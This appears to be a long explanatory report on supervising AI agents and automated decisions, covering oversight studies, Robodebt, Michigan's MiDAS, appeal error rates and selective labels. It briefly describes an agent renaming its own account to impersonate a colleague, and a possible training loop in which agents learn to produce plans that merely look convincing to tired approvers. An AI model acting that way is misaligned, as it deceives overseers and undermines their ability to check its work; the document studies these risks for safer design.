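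A user can also let the agent work and interrupt it when something seems wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

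Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but users who approve nothing in advance may also interrupt more because they have more to correct while the agent works. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped in time.

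How well interruption works depends on how long the agent runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for the user to wait and check the result. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen attentively for that long.

Many organisations have kept agents' runs short. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues found that 68 percent of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 percent took fewer than five. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which reports that they surveyed 306 practitioners, attributes such limits to models that were not yet reliable enough for long runs. These figures are probably out of date for programming. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the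 classifier than under the previous default.

### How developers supervise agents

Even experts seem to rarely watch an agent as it works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result afterwards, but most of them rarely looked at what it was doing in between. One found that redirecting an agent halfway through didn't work, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

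The developers' oversight ranged from reading every line to letting the agent "run wild" on a prototype. To save time, they often assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some glanced over the changes, or trusted the agent more when they didn't know the programming language or library. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary. Developers who delegate a day's work at once may need to supervise differently.

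Passing tests can be a poor guide to whether code is correct, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but still passed the automatic checks. One program, for example, ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

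Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager couldn't have used it to decide which work to check again.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Only 35 cases included a targeted check that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the result without realising what it meant. For the billing program, entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

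The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75 percent of those in the billing task and 8 percent of those in another task, so the overall rate mostly reflects the choice of tasks. Real projects are larger, which probably makes defects harder to find, though developers know their own projects better and have more to lose if they miss a defect.

A longer run gives an error more time to spread before anyone sees it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. The original error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and its effect typically took another 67 percent of the run to become visible. In a 30-step task, that would mean a mistake around step 5 becoming visible around step 25.

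In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A supervisor who checked on it during those turns would have seen an agent waiting, with no sign of the mistake that caused the delay.

In 72 percent of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. Because every run in the sample had failed, the study can't show how often agents recover from such mistakes. It still suggests that supervisors should look closely at the first few decisions instead of spreading their attention evenly over the run.

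### Whether supervising wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it well. Agents can do harmful or irreversible things that nobody foresaw, so people have to supervise them while they work. This takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and knowledge of the task. But agents produce more material than people can read, and they ask for approval so often that people stop considering each request. People who hand over the work also get less practice at it, so they become worse supervisors and approve more mistakes. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that look convincing to a tired person.

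The evidence is strongest for fatigue within a session, where the fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment fits the argument. Attention also seems to fade quickly after a warning. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after an obvious failure and then one correct task. Those 11 cases came from just six people.

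Long-term damage is less certain. Besides research on doctors and other workers, Mitchell and colleagues rely on developers' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Neither shows whether a developer who supervises agents for a year gets worse at finding the agents' mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who often used agents fixed about as many defects as people who rarely did. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the study had only 36 participants and frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with.

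The same participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Part of the improvement may have come from greater suspicion, since they knew the tasks contained traps. Still, the result suggests that the paper's slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", is too broad. Supervising with little feedback and no practice may well make people worse, but good feedback can teach them what to look for.

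The proposed training loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and gives no direct evidence that it has happened. As Mitchell and colleagues suggest, developers could reduce the risk by checking approvals against independent measures of quality before training on them.

Better explanations and activity logs would not solve the problem, because someone must still be alert enough to read them, and they do nothing to relieve a tired employee. This is a good argument against simply adding more explanations. It is less convincing against a classifier that blocks most dangerous commands without asking anyone, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automatic checks for things that don't require human judgement. It is sensible to leave the checks that software does better to software and save people's attention for the rest.

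### Designing for a slow supervisor

The time budget suggests several ways to make supervision easier without expecting people to react faster. Making actions reversible delays the point at which harm becomes permanent. For example, the benefits office's agent could correct a copy of the payroll records, and a caseworker could check the changes before they took effect. The agent could also draft emails to employers and send them only after she approved them.

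Few actions may need this treatment. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the agent actions on its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 300 actions would take two or three that nobody could undo, and the manager could spend several minutes on each. The estimate is an average across many uses, and Claude classified the actions. An agent that writes to claimants would take irreversible actions much more often.

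When an agent fails because of a bad plan, the supervisor needs to change its instructions as well as restore the data. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Automatic checks can shorten the time it takes to notice an error almost to zero. The office knows that the payroll fault affected 100 claimants, so a simple rule could halt the agent if it tries to change more than 150 records, whatever its reason for the changes. A separate program could also compare each change with the payslip on file and halt the agent when the two don't match, which would catch some errors that affect only a few people.

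Stopping the agent also has to be safe. If the office halts it halfway through a claim, it might have corrected the wages but not yet cancelled the suspension. The software should either complete all the changes to a claim or undo them all, and keep paying the claimant in the meantime. The designers need to decide beforehand how to do this at every stage of the work.

To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge recommended letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. The office's five caseworkers together have 500 hours a month for reviews. If they spent 5 percent of that time deciding claims without the software, at 30 minutes a claim, each would decide ten a month. They could practise on real claims, which need deciding anyway.

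Working through ten ordinary claims a month might keep a caseworker's knowledge of the benefit rules fresh, but it won't prepare her for a fault that appears once in two years. To practise for rare faults, the office could replay the week when the payroll company mistakenly doubled people's wages, give the supervisor the same screens he had then, and check whether he stops the right suspensions before the bank's Thursday deadline.

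## Correcting fully automated decisions after they take effect

If software suspends a benefit without anyone checking the file, the claimant is usually the first person who can spot a mistake. The office then needs five safeguards to replace a caseworker's review.

1. The office tells the claimant about the decision before the money stops, through a channel she actually uses.
2. It gives reasons she can act on. A woman paid every four weeks can see what went wrong if the office writes, "Your employer reported £1,240 for October and you declared £620." She can do nothing with "our system has flagged your claim".
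3. It waits before doing anything it can't undo. The office can recover an overpayment next year, but it can't reverse an eviction.
4. A person with the power to restart the payment decides her appeal quickly.
5. The office repairs all similar cases. If her appeal reveals that the software counted two paydays as double wages, the office also corrects the claims of everyone else paid every four weeks, whether or not they complained.

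A legal right to contest the decision, such as the one in the GDPR, provides part of the fourth safeguard. That right is of little use to someone who never learns of the decision or can't tell how the office reached it.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department had compared tax records with declared income for years before Robodebt. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. Under Robodebt, the department set out to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. These figures come from the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

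The tax records contained only the total an employer had paid someone over a period, often the whole year, and the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights in that period unless the person supplied better information. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in a job from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then leaves to study and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight from January to June. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400 a fortnight.

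| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Her averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on her averaged earnings | None claimed | $200 |

The software calculates that she was overpaid $300 in each of 13 fortnights and raises a debt of $3,900. A 10 percent penalty brings it to $4,290. But she owes nothing, because the law based her benefit on what she earned in each fortnight. Austaxpolicy describes a similar real case, in which Deanna Amato worked for six months and then studied, and the department averaged her income over the full year.

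The department also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe a debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Some of their employers had since gone out of business, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online.

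In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact, and the system averaged the income of those who didn't. Replying could lead to the same result. The woman in the example could truthfully confirm that she had earned $26,000 that year without being warned that the software would then spread it over 26 fortnights. By 27 January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had been through the online process, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

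The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The social services department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not comply with the legislation. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when the press was reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts.

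Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that tribunals struck down averaging in numerous individual cases, but the scheme continued until 2019. A successful appeal cancelled that person's debt, but the software kept raising the same kind of debt against others. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government reduced all the averaged debts to zero the following year. By then the scheme had affected more than 500,000 people, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

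The welfare agency responded faster when a problem later arose with a different method, income apportionment. In *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*, the ombudsman, Iain Anderson, recounts that after a tribunal sent some debts back for recalculation, the agency paused about 13,000 debt reviews while it sought legal advice. Pausing prevents further wrong decisions but doesn't correct those already made.

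### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency let its MiDAS computer system find fraud and impose penalties automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. The state's penalties were four times the disputed amount, the highest in the country, according to Government Technology.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency completed a review of 40,195 fraud findings that its computer had made alone and nobody had appealed, and reversed 85 percent of them (the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017)). It also reversed 44 percent of another 22,589 findings, in which an investigator had taken part. The 85 percent figure is a better error rate for the automated findings than the often-quoted 93 percent, which comes from an early, partial review. In that review, the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades'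 *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017)).

In most of the reversed cases, the agency decided that it had overpaid the claimant but that she hadn't intended fraud. She might still have owed the overpayment, but not the penalty.

Michigan had also made an averaging mistake similar to Australia's. Partway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the agency reported that 72 percent of the reversals came from spreading a person's wages over a whole quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March therefore appeared to have earned wages in March and hidden them. Staff had handled these cases, so involving a person didn't prevent the error when the agency's own practice was wrong.

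Compensation was slow and reached few people. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017, but a separate $20 million class-action settlement received final approval only in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). MiDAS had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, 2023). This group numbered about 3,000 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). They waited more than eight years after the agency stopped the practice.

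### Why appeals miss most errors

Appeals had resolved 4,955 of Michigan's roughly 67,700 fraud cases, or 7 percent. The agency then reviewed its findings and reversed about 44,000 that nobody had appealed. Counting errors only through appeals would have missed nearly all of the wrong findings.

People who receive a wrong decision may never see the notice, or may not understand it. They may lack the documents to prove the decision wrong, or assume that the computer is right. Some will decide that the amount of money isn't worth the trouble of challenging the decision.

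More recent figures come from Medicare Advantage plans in the United States. These are private plans that people eligible for Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, can choose instead of the government's own coverage. Insurers must approve many treatments in advance. Staff review many of these requests, so not all refusals are fully automated decisions, but inferring the error rate from appeals raises the same problem.

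In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in whole or in part, or 7.7 percent of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly (KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026)). In 2025, six large insurers refused 12 percent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 percent of the refusals that people appealed (KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026)). They didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so the latest figures on how often people appeal are from 2024. The 2024 and 2025 data cover different insurers and requests, so the lower success rate in 2025 may not reflect a real change.

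The reversal rate for appeals is easy to mistake for the rate for all refusals. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) reports that patients won about half of their appeals, but its headline applies that rate to all refusals. In 2024, people appealed 11.5 percent of refusals, and insurers reversed about 81 percent of those, or about 9 percent of all refusals. The figures don't show how many of the other 3.6 million refusals were wrong.

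The success rate of appeals can't fill that gap, because appealed refusals aren't a random sample. A doctor is probably more likely to appeal when the patient clearly qualifies. KFF notes that an appeal may also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the original refusal may have been reasonable. And insurers may reverse refusals more readily because any refusal they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

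The success rate of appeals also varies by type of care. In June 2024, insurers reversed 95 percent of appealed refusals of nursing-facility care, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. They reversed 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals (American Hospital Association).

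### What a random re-examination adds

An earlier report by the same watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, measured the error rate directly. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), experts re-examined 247 randomly selected refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13.3 percent of the refused requests (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent) met Medicare's rules and would probably have been approved under the government's own plan. More than 80 percent of appeals succeeded that year, so assuming that the same share of all refusals were wrong would have overstated the error rate about sixfold.

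The insurers reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that someone appealed, but only 2.8 percent of all refusals were both wrong and reversed within three months. Roughly four in five wrongly refused patients still had no approval by then, because most of them had not appealed.

The insurers' trade group, AHIP, called the findings misleading and pointed out that insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018 (ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022)). By that measure, wrongful refusals affected less than 1 percent of requests. This is a fair defence of the insurers' overall record, but it doesn't change the estimated share of refusals that were wrongful. The vague rules on insurers' own clinical criteria are a more serious problem for the findings, because the watchdog couldn't tell whether regulators would have considered all these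 refusals improper.

The share of appeals that succeed can also understate the error rate. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the Michigan agency's decisions that came before them, while the agency itself reversed 85 percent of MiDAS's unappealed findings. The comparison is rough because the judges' figure covers all kinds of cases.

Suppose the benefits office lets 10,000 suspensions take effect without review, and 500 are wrong. Sixty of the wrongly suspended claimants appeal and win, while 40 of the rightly suspended ones appeal and lose. The office could estimate its errors in three ways.

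| Method | Estimated wrongful suspensions |
|---|---|
| Count the successful appeals | 60 |
| Apply the appellants' 60 percent success rate to everyone | 6,000 |
| Re-examine 400 random suspensions and find 20 wrong | 500, with a plausible range of about 300 to 800 |

Random checks can also uncover faults that affect many people. When the watchdog asked one insurer about a single refused payment, the insurer discovered a programming error that might have affected 163 more. The provider whose payment was refused didn't have to complain first.

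### Approving automatically and refusing by hand

Automation is easier to accept when it can only give people what they asked for. An office can let software grant claims that clearly meet the rules and send the rest to a caseworker, so that only a person can refuse a claim. Michigan has reserved fraud findings for trained staff since August 2015. According to KFF, a group of American health insurers has promised to give more approvals in real time by 2027.

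This arrangement saves a lot of staff time. Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved 48.7 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024. If software could safely make all of those approvals, staff would have to examine only about one request in 13. The arrangement also lets staff focus on refusals, which are worth reviewing under the break-even rule at a much lower error rate than payments are.

Letting only people issue refusals doesn't ensure that the refusals are correct. Clinical staff reviewed requests at the Medicare insurers, yet 13 percent of the refusals in the 2019 study were wrong. The office therefore still needs an appeal route and random checks of its caseworkers' refusals.

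It also has to define a favourable decision. In 2024, 27 percent of the Medicare refusals were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions. If software may grant part of a request without human review, it can also refuse the rest without review. The office should treat anything less than the full request as a refusal, and should also count it as a refusal when an applicant has waited too long for an answer.

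Easy approval can also hurt recipients later. Michigan paid unemployment claims quickly during the pandemic, and its auditor estimated that it overpaid $3.9 billion (WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021)). The state's unemployment agency replied that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to hurry (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023)). The agency asked many people to repay the money, and took it from some people's wages and tax refunds while they were still contesting the demand (Michigan Public's *Legislature expected to OK settlement in class-action suit against unemployment agency* (2024)). An office that approves claims automatically should limit when it can reclaim money from people who gave accurate information, because otherwise its approvals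 are only provisional.

Other approvals harm people who have no part in the case. If software licenses an unsafe childminder, the applicant is content and the children's parents never hear of the decision. If it assigns a council flat to one family, another family doesn't get it. Nobody is likely to appeal a wrongful approval of this kind, so the appeal figures will make it look as if there are no errors.

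Automatic approval therefore suits decisions where a mistake mainly costs the office money. For licences that affect other people's safety, a person should also review the riskier approvals. For flats and other scarce goods, someone should check the ranking before anyone receives an offer, because approving one applicant means refusing another. In all these cases, the office should re-examine a random sample of the software's approvals.

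### A minimum specification for appeals

An office that lets software suspend benefits without review could use the following as a minimum. The suggested time limits are for a monthly payment and should be much shorter for a driver locked out of the app he earns his living from.

| Part of the route | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Notice | The office writes and either phones or texts at least 14 days before the payment stops |
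| Reasons | It states the amounts, dates and sources it used, and which documents would change the result |
| Starting an appeal | The claimant can appeal online, on paper, by phone or in person, and can send evidence later |
| Burden of proof | The office must establish the facts, and doesn't treat silence as proof of debt or fraud |
| Payment meanwhile | The payment continues and the office collects nothing until it has decided the appeal |
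| Deadline | An officer decides within 10 working days, or within two if the claimant could lose her home or go without food |
| Missed deadline | The payment continues until there is a decision |
| Independence | The officer had no part in the decision or in running the software, and examines the evidence before seeing the score |
| Power | The officer can cancel the suspension, restart the payment the same day and send any arrears |
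| Second appeal | If the officer upholds the suspension, the case goes automatically to an outside tribunal |
| Similar cases | If the cause could affect others, the office halts those suspensions at once and corrects them within 30 days |

Some of these rules already exist elsewhere. In a $55 million settlement that affects more than 23,000 workers, Michigan agreed not to collect overpayments until people had exhausted their appeals and had a chance to request a waiver (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit*, 2025). The automatic second appeal follows Medicare Advantage, so a sick or discouraged person doesn't have to apply again.

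An independent review requires separate evidence as well as a different person. An appeals officer who relies on the same payroll feed as the software will repeat its errors, so she needs to check payslips or bank statements, or call the employer.

The office may sometimes have to act before giving notice, for example when a thief has redirected a claimant's benefit to the thief's own account. It can then block payments to that account immediately, but it should contact the claimant the same day and have a person examine the case within 24 hours.

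Continuing payments during appeals can prevent more harm than it costs. In the example with 100 appeals, suppose each claimant receives one more payment before the decision. The office loses £200 on each of the 40 rightly suspended claimants, or £8,000, but spares the 60 wrongly suspended claimants harm that it values at £800 each, or £48,000. More rightly suspended claimants would presumably appeal if that kept their payments going, but the benefits would exceed the costs until 240 of them did. If appeals took so long that each claimant received four payments instead of one, that limit would fall to 60. An office that wants to keep paying people while they appeal therefore needs enough officers to decide quickly.

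## Feeding outcomes and corrections back to operators and the model

When an appeals officer restarts a claimant's payment, the office still has to report the result to the caseworker who approved the suspension and the engineers who maintain the software.

### Two loops and one log

Suppose a caseworker approved the suspension of the claimant who earns £620 every four weeks. The result should reach the caseworker in four steps.

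1. The log stores what the software recommended and what she decided.
2. An appeals officer compares the payslips with the payroll entries and finds that the claimant declared her wages correctly.
3. The office sends the caseworker the file, with her original answer, the result and the document that settled it.
4. The next time the software reports double wages, she checks the pay dates.

The same case can also lead to a change in the software.

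1. An analyst collects the month's overrides, successful appeals and errors from random checks, and confirms which outputs were wrong.
2. She groups the errors by cause and finds 30 that involve four-weekly paydays.
3. The engineers choose a remedy. Here they change a rule, so that the software compares wages with the weeks they cover. If too many honest claimants scored just above 80, managers could raise the threshold instead.
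4. The engineers test the change on old files and release it as a new version. The office tells caseworkers which error has gone, so that they stop expecting it.

Retraining the model would be a poor way to fix the payday error, because thirty corrected cases among several hundred thousand old ones might hardly change the scores. The new rule fixes every such claim at once. Retraining is more useful when the model has learned a misleading pattern that nobody can write down as a rule.

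Both loops depend on the same log.

| What to log | Use to the caseworker | Use to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The output and evidence on her screen | Reminds her what she knew at the time | Shows what the software really produced that day |
| Her own judgement before she saw the output | Shows whether the software changed her mind | Provides an opinion that doesn't copy the software |
| Her reason for an override, and the document behind it | Lets her check her reasoning | Points to the cause of the error |
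| The final result, its date and who established it | Tells her whether she was right | Provides an answer to test the software against |
| The versions of the model, threshold and data | Tells her whether the lesson still applies | Shows which version made the error |

The log should cover approvals as well as overrides. Otherwise the office can't go back and find the errors that caseworkers let through.

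### Why operators often can't learn from outcomes

People can learn how far to trust a system if they quickly find out when it was wrong. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its accuracy within a few rounds. According to the paper, such quick and clear feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gave participants no feedback, because professionals often get none or get it very late.

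A late result is also hard to connect with its cause. A caseworker who hears in March about the result of an October suspension may not remember the file, and the software may have changed since. The problem gets worse when advice comes from several sources. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this in a game whose players take recommendations from several AI agents and must work out from the results which ones to trust.

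Operators never learn the outcomes of many of their decisions. Each month the benefits office's caseworkers approve 150 wrongful suspensions and wrongly cancel 51 justified ones. If 12 percent of wrongly suspended claimants appeal and win, the caseworkers can learn of only 18 of these 201 mistakes, or fewer than four per caseworker. All 18 are wrongful suspensions, because a fraudster whose payments continue has no reason to appeal. A caseworker who learned only from appeals might conclude that she suspends too readily and start cancelling more of the justified suspensions.

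Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect the county will investigate, had even less feedback to learn from. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that they didn't learn what happened to families afterwards, except in rare cases where a child died or nearly died. Such cases may make a screener more careful about dismissing reports, but she learns nothing from them about needless investigations. The screeners also knew little about the county's risk tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that found them playing a game together to learn more about it.

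Telling people the outcome doesn't always improve their decisions much. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could revise their own. Some then learned what the couple had decided. This feedback made people follow the AI more, and its effect was more reliable than that of explanations. The AI predicted better than people did, so following it should have helped, but accuracy improved only modestly.

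Feedback led some participants to overreact. Some moved their estimate past the AI's, and others moved away from it, often after its advice had misled them on the previous couple. One outcome is weak evidence of the AI's accuracy, because an AI that gives couples a 70 percent chance should be "wrong" about three in ten of them.

The benefits office could reduce this problem by reporting results in groups. A caseworker learns more from "Of your last 40 approvals involving back pay, nine were wrong" than from one upsetting appeal. The office has to recheck a random sample of her decisions to get such figures, including suspensions she cancelled. It should still send her single cases when the file contained a clear answer, such as the payslips of the woman paid every four weeks.

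### Selective labels

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its repayment data cover only the people its loan officers approved. These data are selective labels, like the records of released defendants in the Wisconsin bail trial.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a student advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI would have decided differently from a loan officer, he could check whether the borrower repaid only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused loan was never made.

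Without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, it can be impossible to say whether the officers or the AI make better decisions. Suppose officers refused 400 of 1,000 applicants, and the AI would have approved 100 of them. The AI made 100 fewer errors than the officers on those 100 applicants if all of them would have repaid, and 100 more if all would have defaulted. Another year of the same kind of data wouldn't settle the question, because the outcomes for refused applicants would still be missing.

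*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes contraction, a method that uses differences in leniency among decision-makers to make some comparisons between their decisions and a model's. For example, two loan officers might each receive 1,000 similar applicants, with the lenient one approving 900 and the strict one 700. The model ranks the lenient officer's 900 borrowers by risk, and the researchers remove the 200 ranked riskiest. They know how all the remaining 700 turned out. If 45 of them defaulted, compared with 60 of the strict officer's 700, the model chose better at the same approval rate.

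The method works only if the officers get similar applicants, for example because the bank assigns files at random. It also can't test a model that would lend to people whom even the lenient officer refused, though those might be the people the bank most wants to know about.

Retraining on selective labels can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a decision-maker accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them have the same outcome. Retraining on their records pushes the weight on that feature to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no counterexamples.

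Engineers can try to fill in missing outcomes, but a model's predictions can depend heavily on how they do it. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared several defensible ways of filling in such outcomes. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes but made drastically different predictions for the others, so an ordinary accuracy test couldn't show which to use. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead scores the two groups separately and judges predictions for the uncertain cases against experts' opinions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also draws on experts, using cases where their decisions are consistent,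 although experts can be consistently wrong.

The benefits office is in a better position than the bank, because it can investigate any claim and find out whether the claimant declared her wages. Its data are selective mainly because it investigates the claims the software flags, so it can fix much of the problem by also investigating some claims at random. A bank can learn about refused applicants only by lending to some of them. It might approve a small random share of those just below its cut-off and accept a higher default rate among them.

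### When caseworkers' corrections become training data

Caseworkers' decisions are convenient training data because the office already has thousands of them. Each decision supplies a label, the answer that engineers treat as correct when they train or test a model, but many of these labels are wrong. The caseworkers review 2,000 suspensions a month, of which 300 are software errors. With a catch rate of 50 percent and a false reversal rate of 3 percent, they produce the following labels.

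| Software's output | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 300 cases | 150 errors corrected | 150 errors endorsed |
| Right in 1,700 cases | 1,649 outputs accepted | 51 outputs reversed |
| Total | 1,799 | 201 |

About one label in ten is wrong. The software made 300 errors, which is more than the labels contain, so training on these labels might help a little. Testing on them is more dangerous, because the office would give the current software the same score as a new model that made no errors. The caseworkers changed 201 of the current software's outputs (150 rightly and 51 wrongly), so it would seem to be wrong in 201 cases. The new model would also seem to be wrong in 201 cases, because it would disagree with the 201 wrong labels.

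If the caseworkers were worse reviewers, catching only 30 percent of the errors and reversing 8 percent of the correct outputs, the current software would seem to make 226 errors and the perfect model 346, so the office would prefer the current software.

Collecting more labels won't help if caseworkers keep making the same mistakes. A caseworker who seldom recognises back pay will keep approving the software's mistaken fraud flags on those claims, and a model trained on her decisions will learn that back pay is a sign of fraud. Automation bias adds to the problem, because when a caseworker approves whatever she sees, the software's own output becomes a training label.

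Training only on overrides isn't safe either, since a quarter of these 201 overrides were wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates "corrective" overrides, which change a wrong output, from "detrimental" ones, which change a right output. The office should check which kind an override is before treating it as a correction.

To do so, the office could have a second person check all 201 overrides and a random tenth of the 1,799 approvals, using payslips or bank statements as well as the original file. The 180 sampled approvals should contain about 15 errors. Each sampled approval represents ten cases, so the office can estimate that caseworkers endorsed about 150 errors in total. At 15 minutes a file, these checks take 95 hours a month, nearly all the reviewing time of a sixth caseworker. That is a lot for a small office, which could check fewer files each month and wait longer before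 retraining.

Correct labels can also mislead if the decision changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) notes that investigating a family can affect the chance of the outcomes that a child-welfare model predicts. If a social worker's visit prevents harm, the record shows that the child came to no harm, and a model could learn that similar children don't need a visit.

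### When the model decides where to look

A model that selects which cases people examine can also distort its own data. Suppose the office audits 1,000 claims a month from two equally large groups of claimants, and 10 percent of the claims in each group are fraudulent. Out of habit, it audits 600 claims from group A and 400 from group B, and finds 60 frauds in A and 40 in B.

If the office divides its audits in proportion to the frauds it found, group A gets 600 again. The next month's results will look much the same, and the office may take them as confirmation that A is the bigger problem. If it instead sends every audit to the group where it found more fraud, it will discover 100 frauds in A and none in B, and fraud in B could double without anyone noticing.

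Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how such loops develop in a simplified model of policing. In the model, an urn contains red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day, a police officer draws a ball at random and goes to the matching area. The officer returns the ball and, if he finds a crime, adds another of the same colour.

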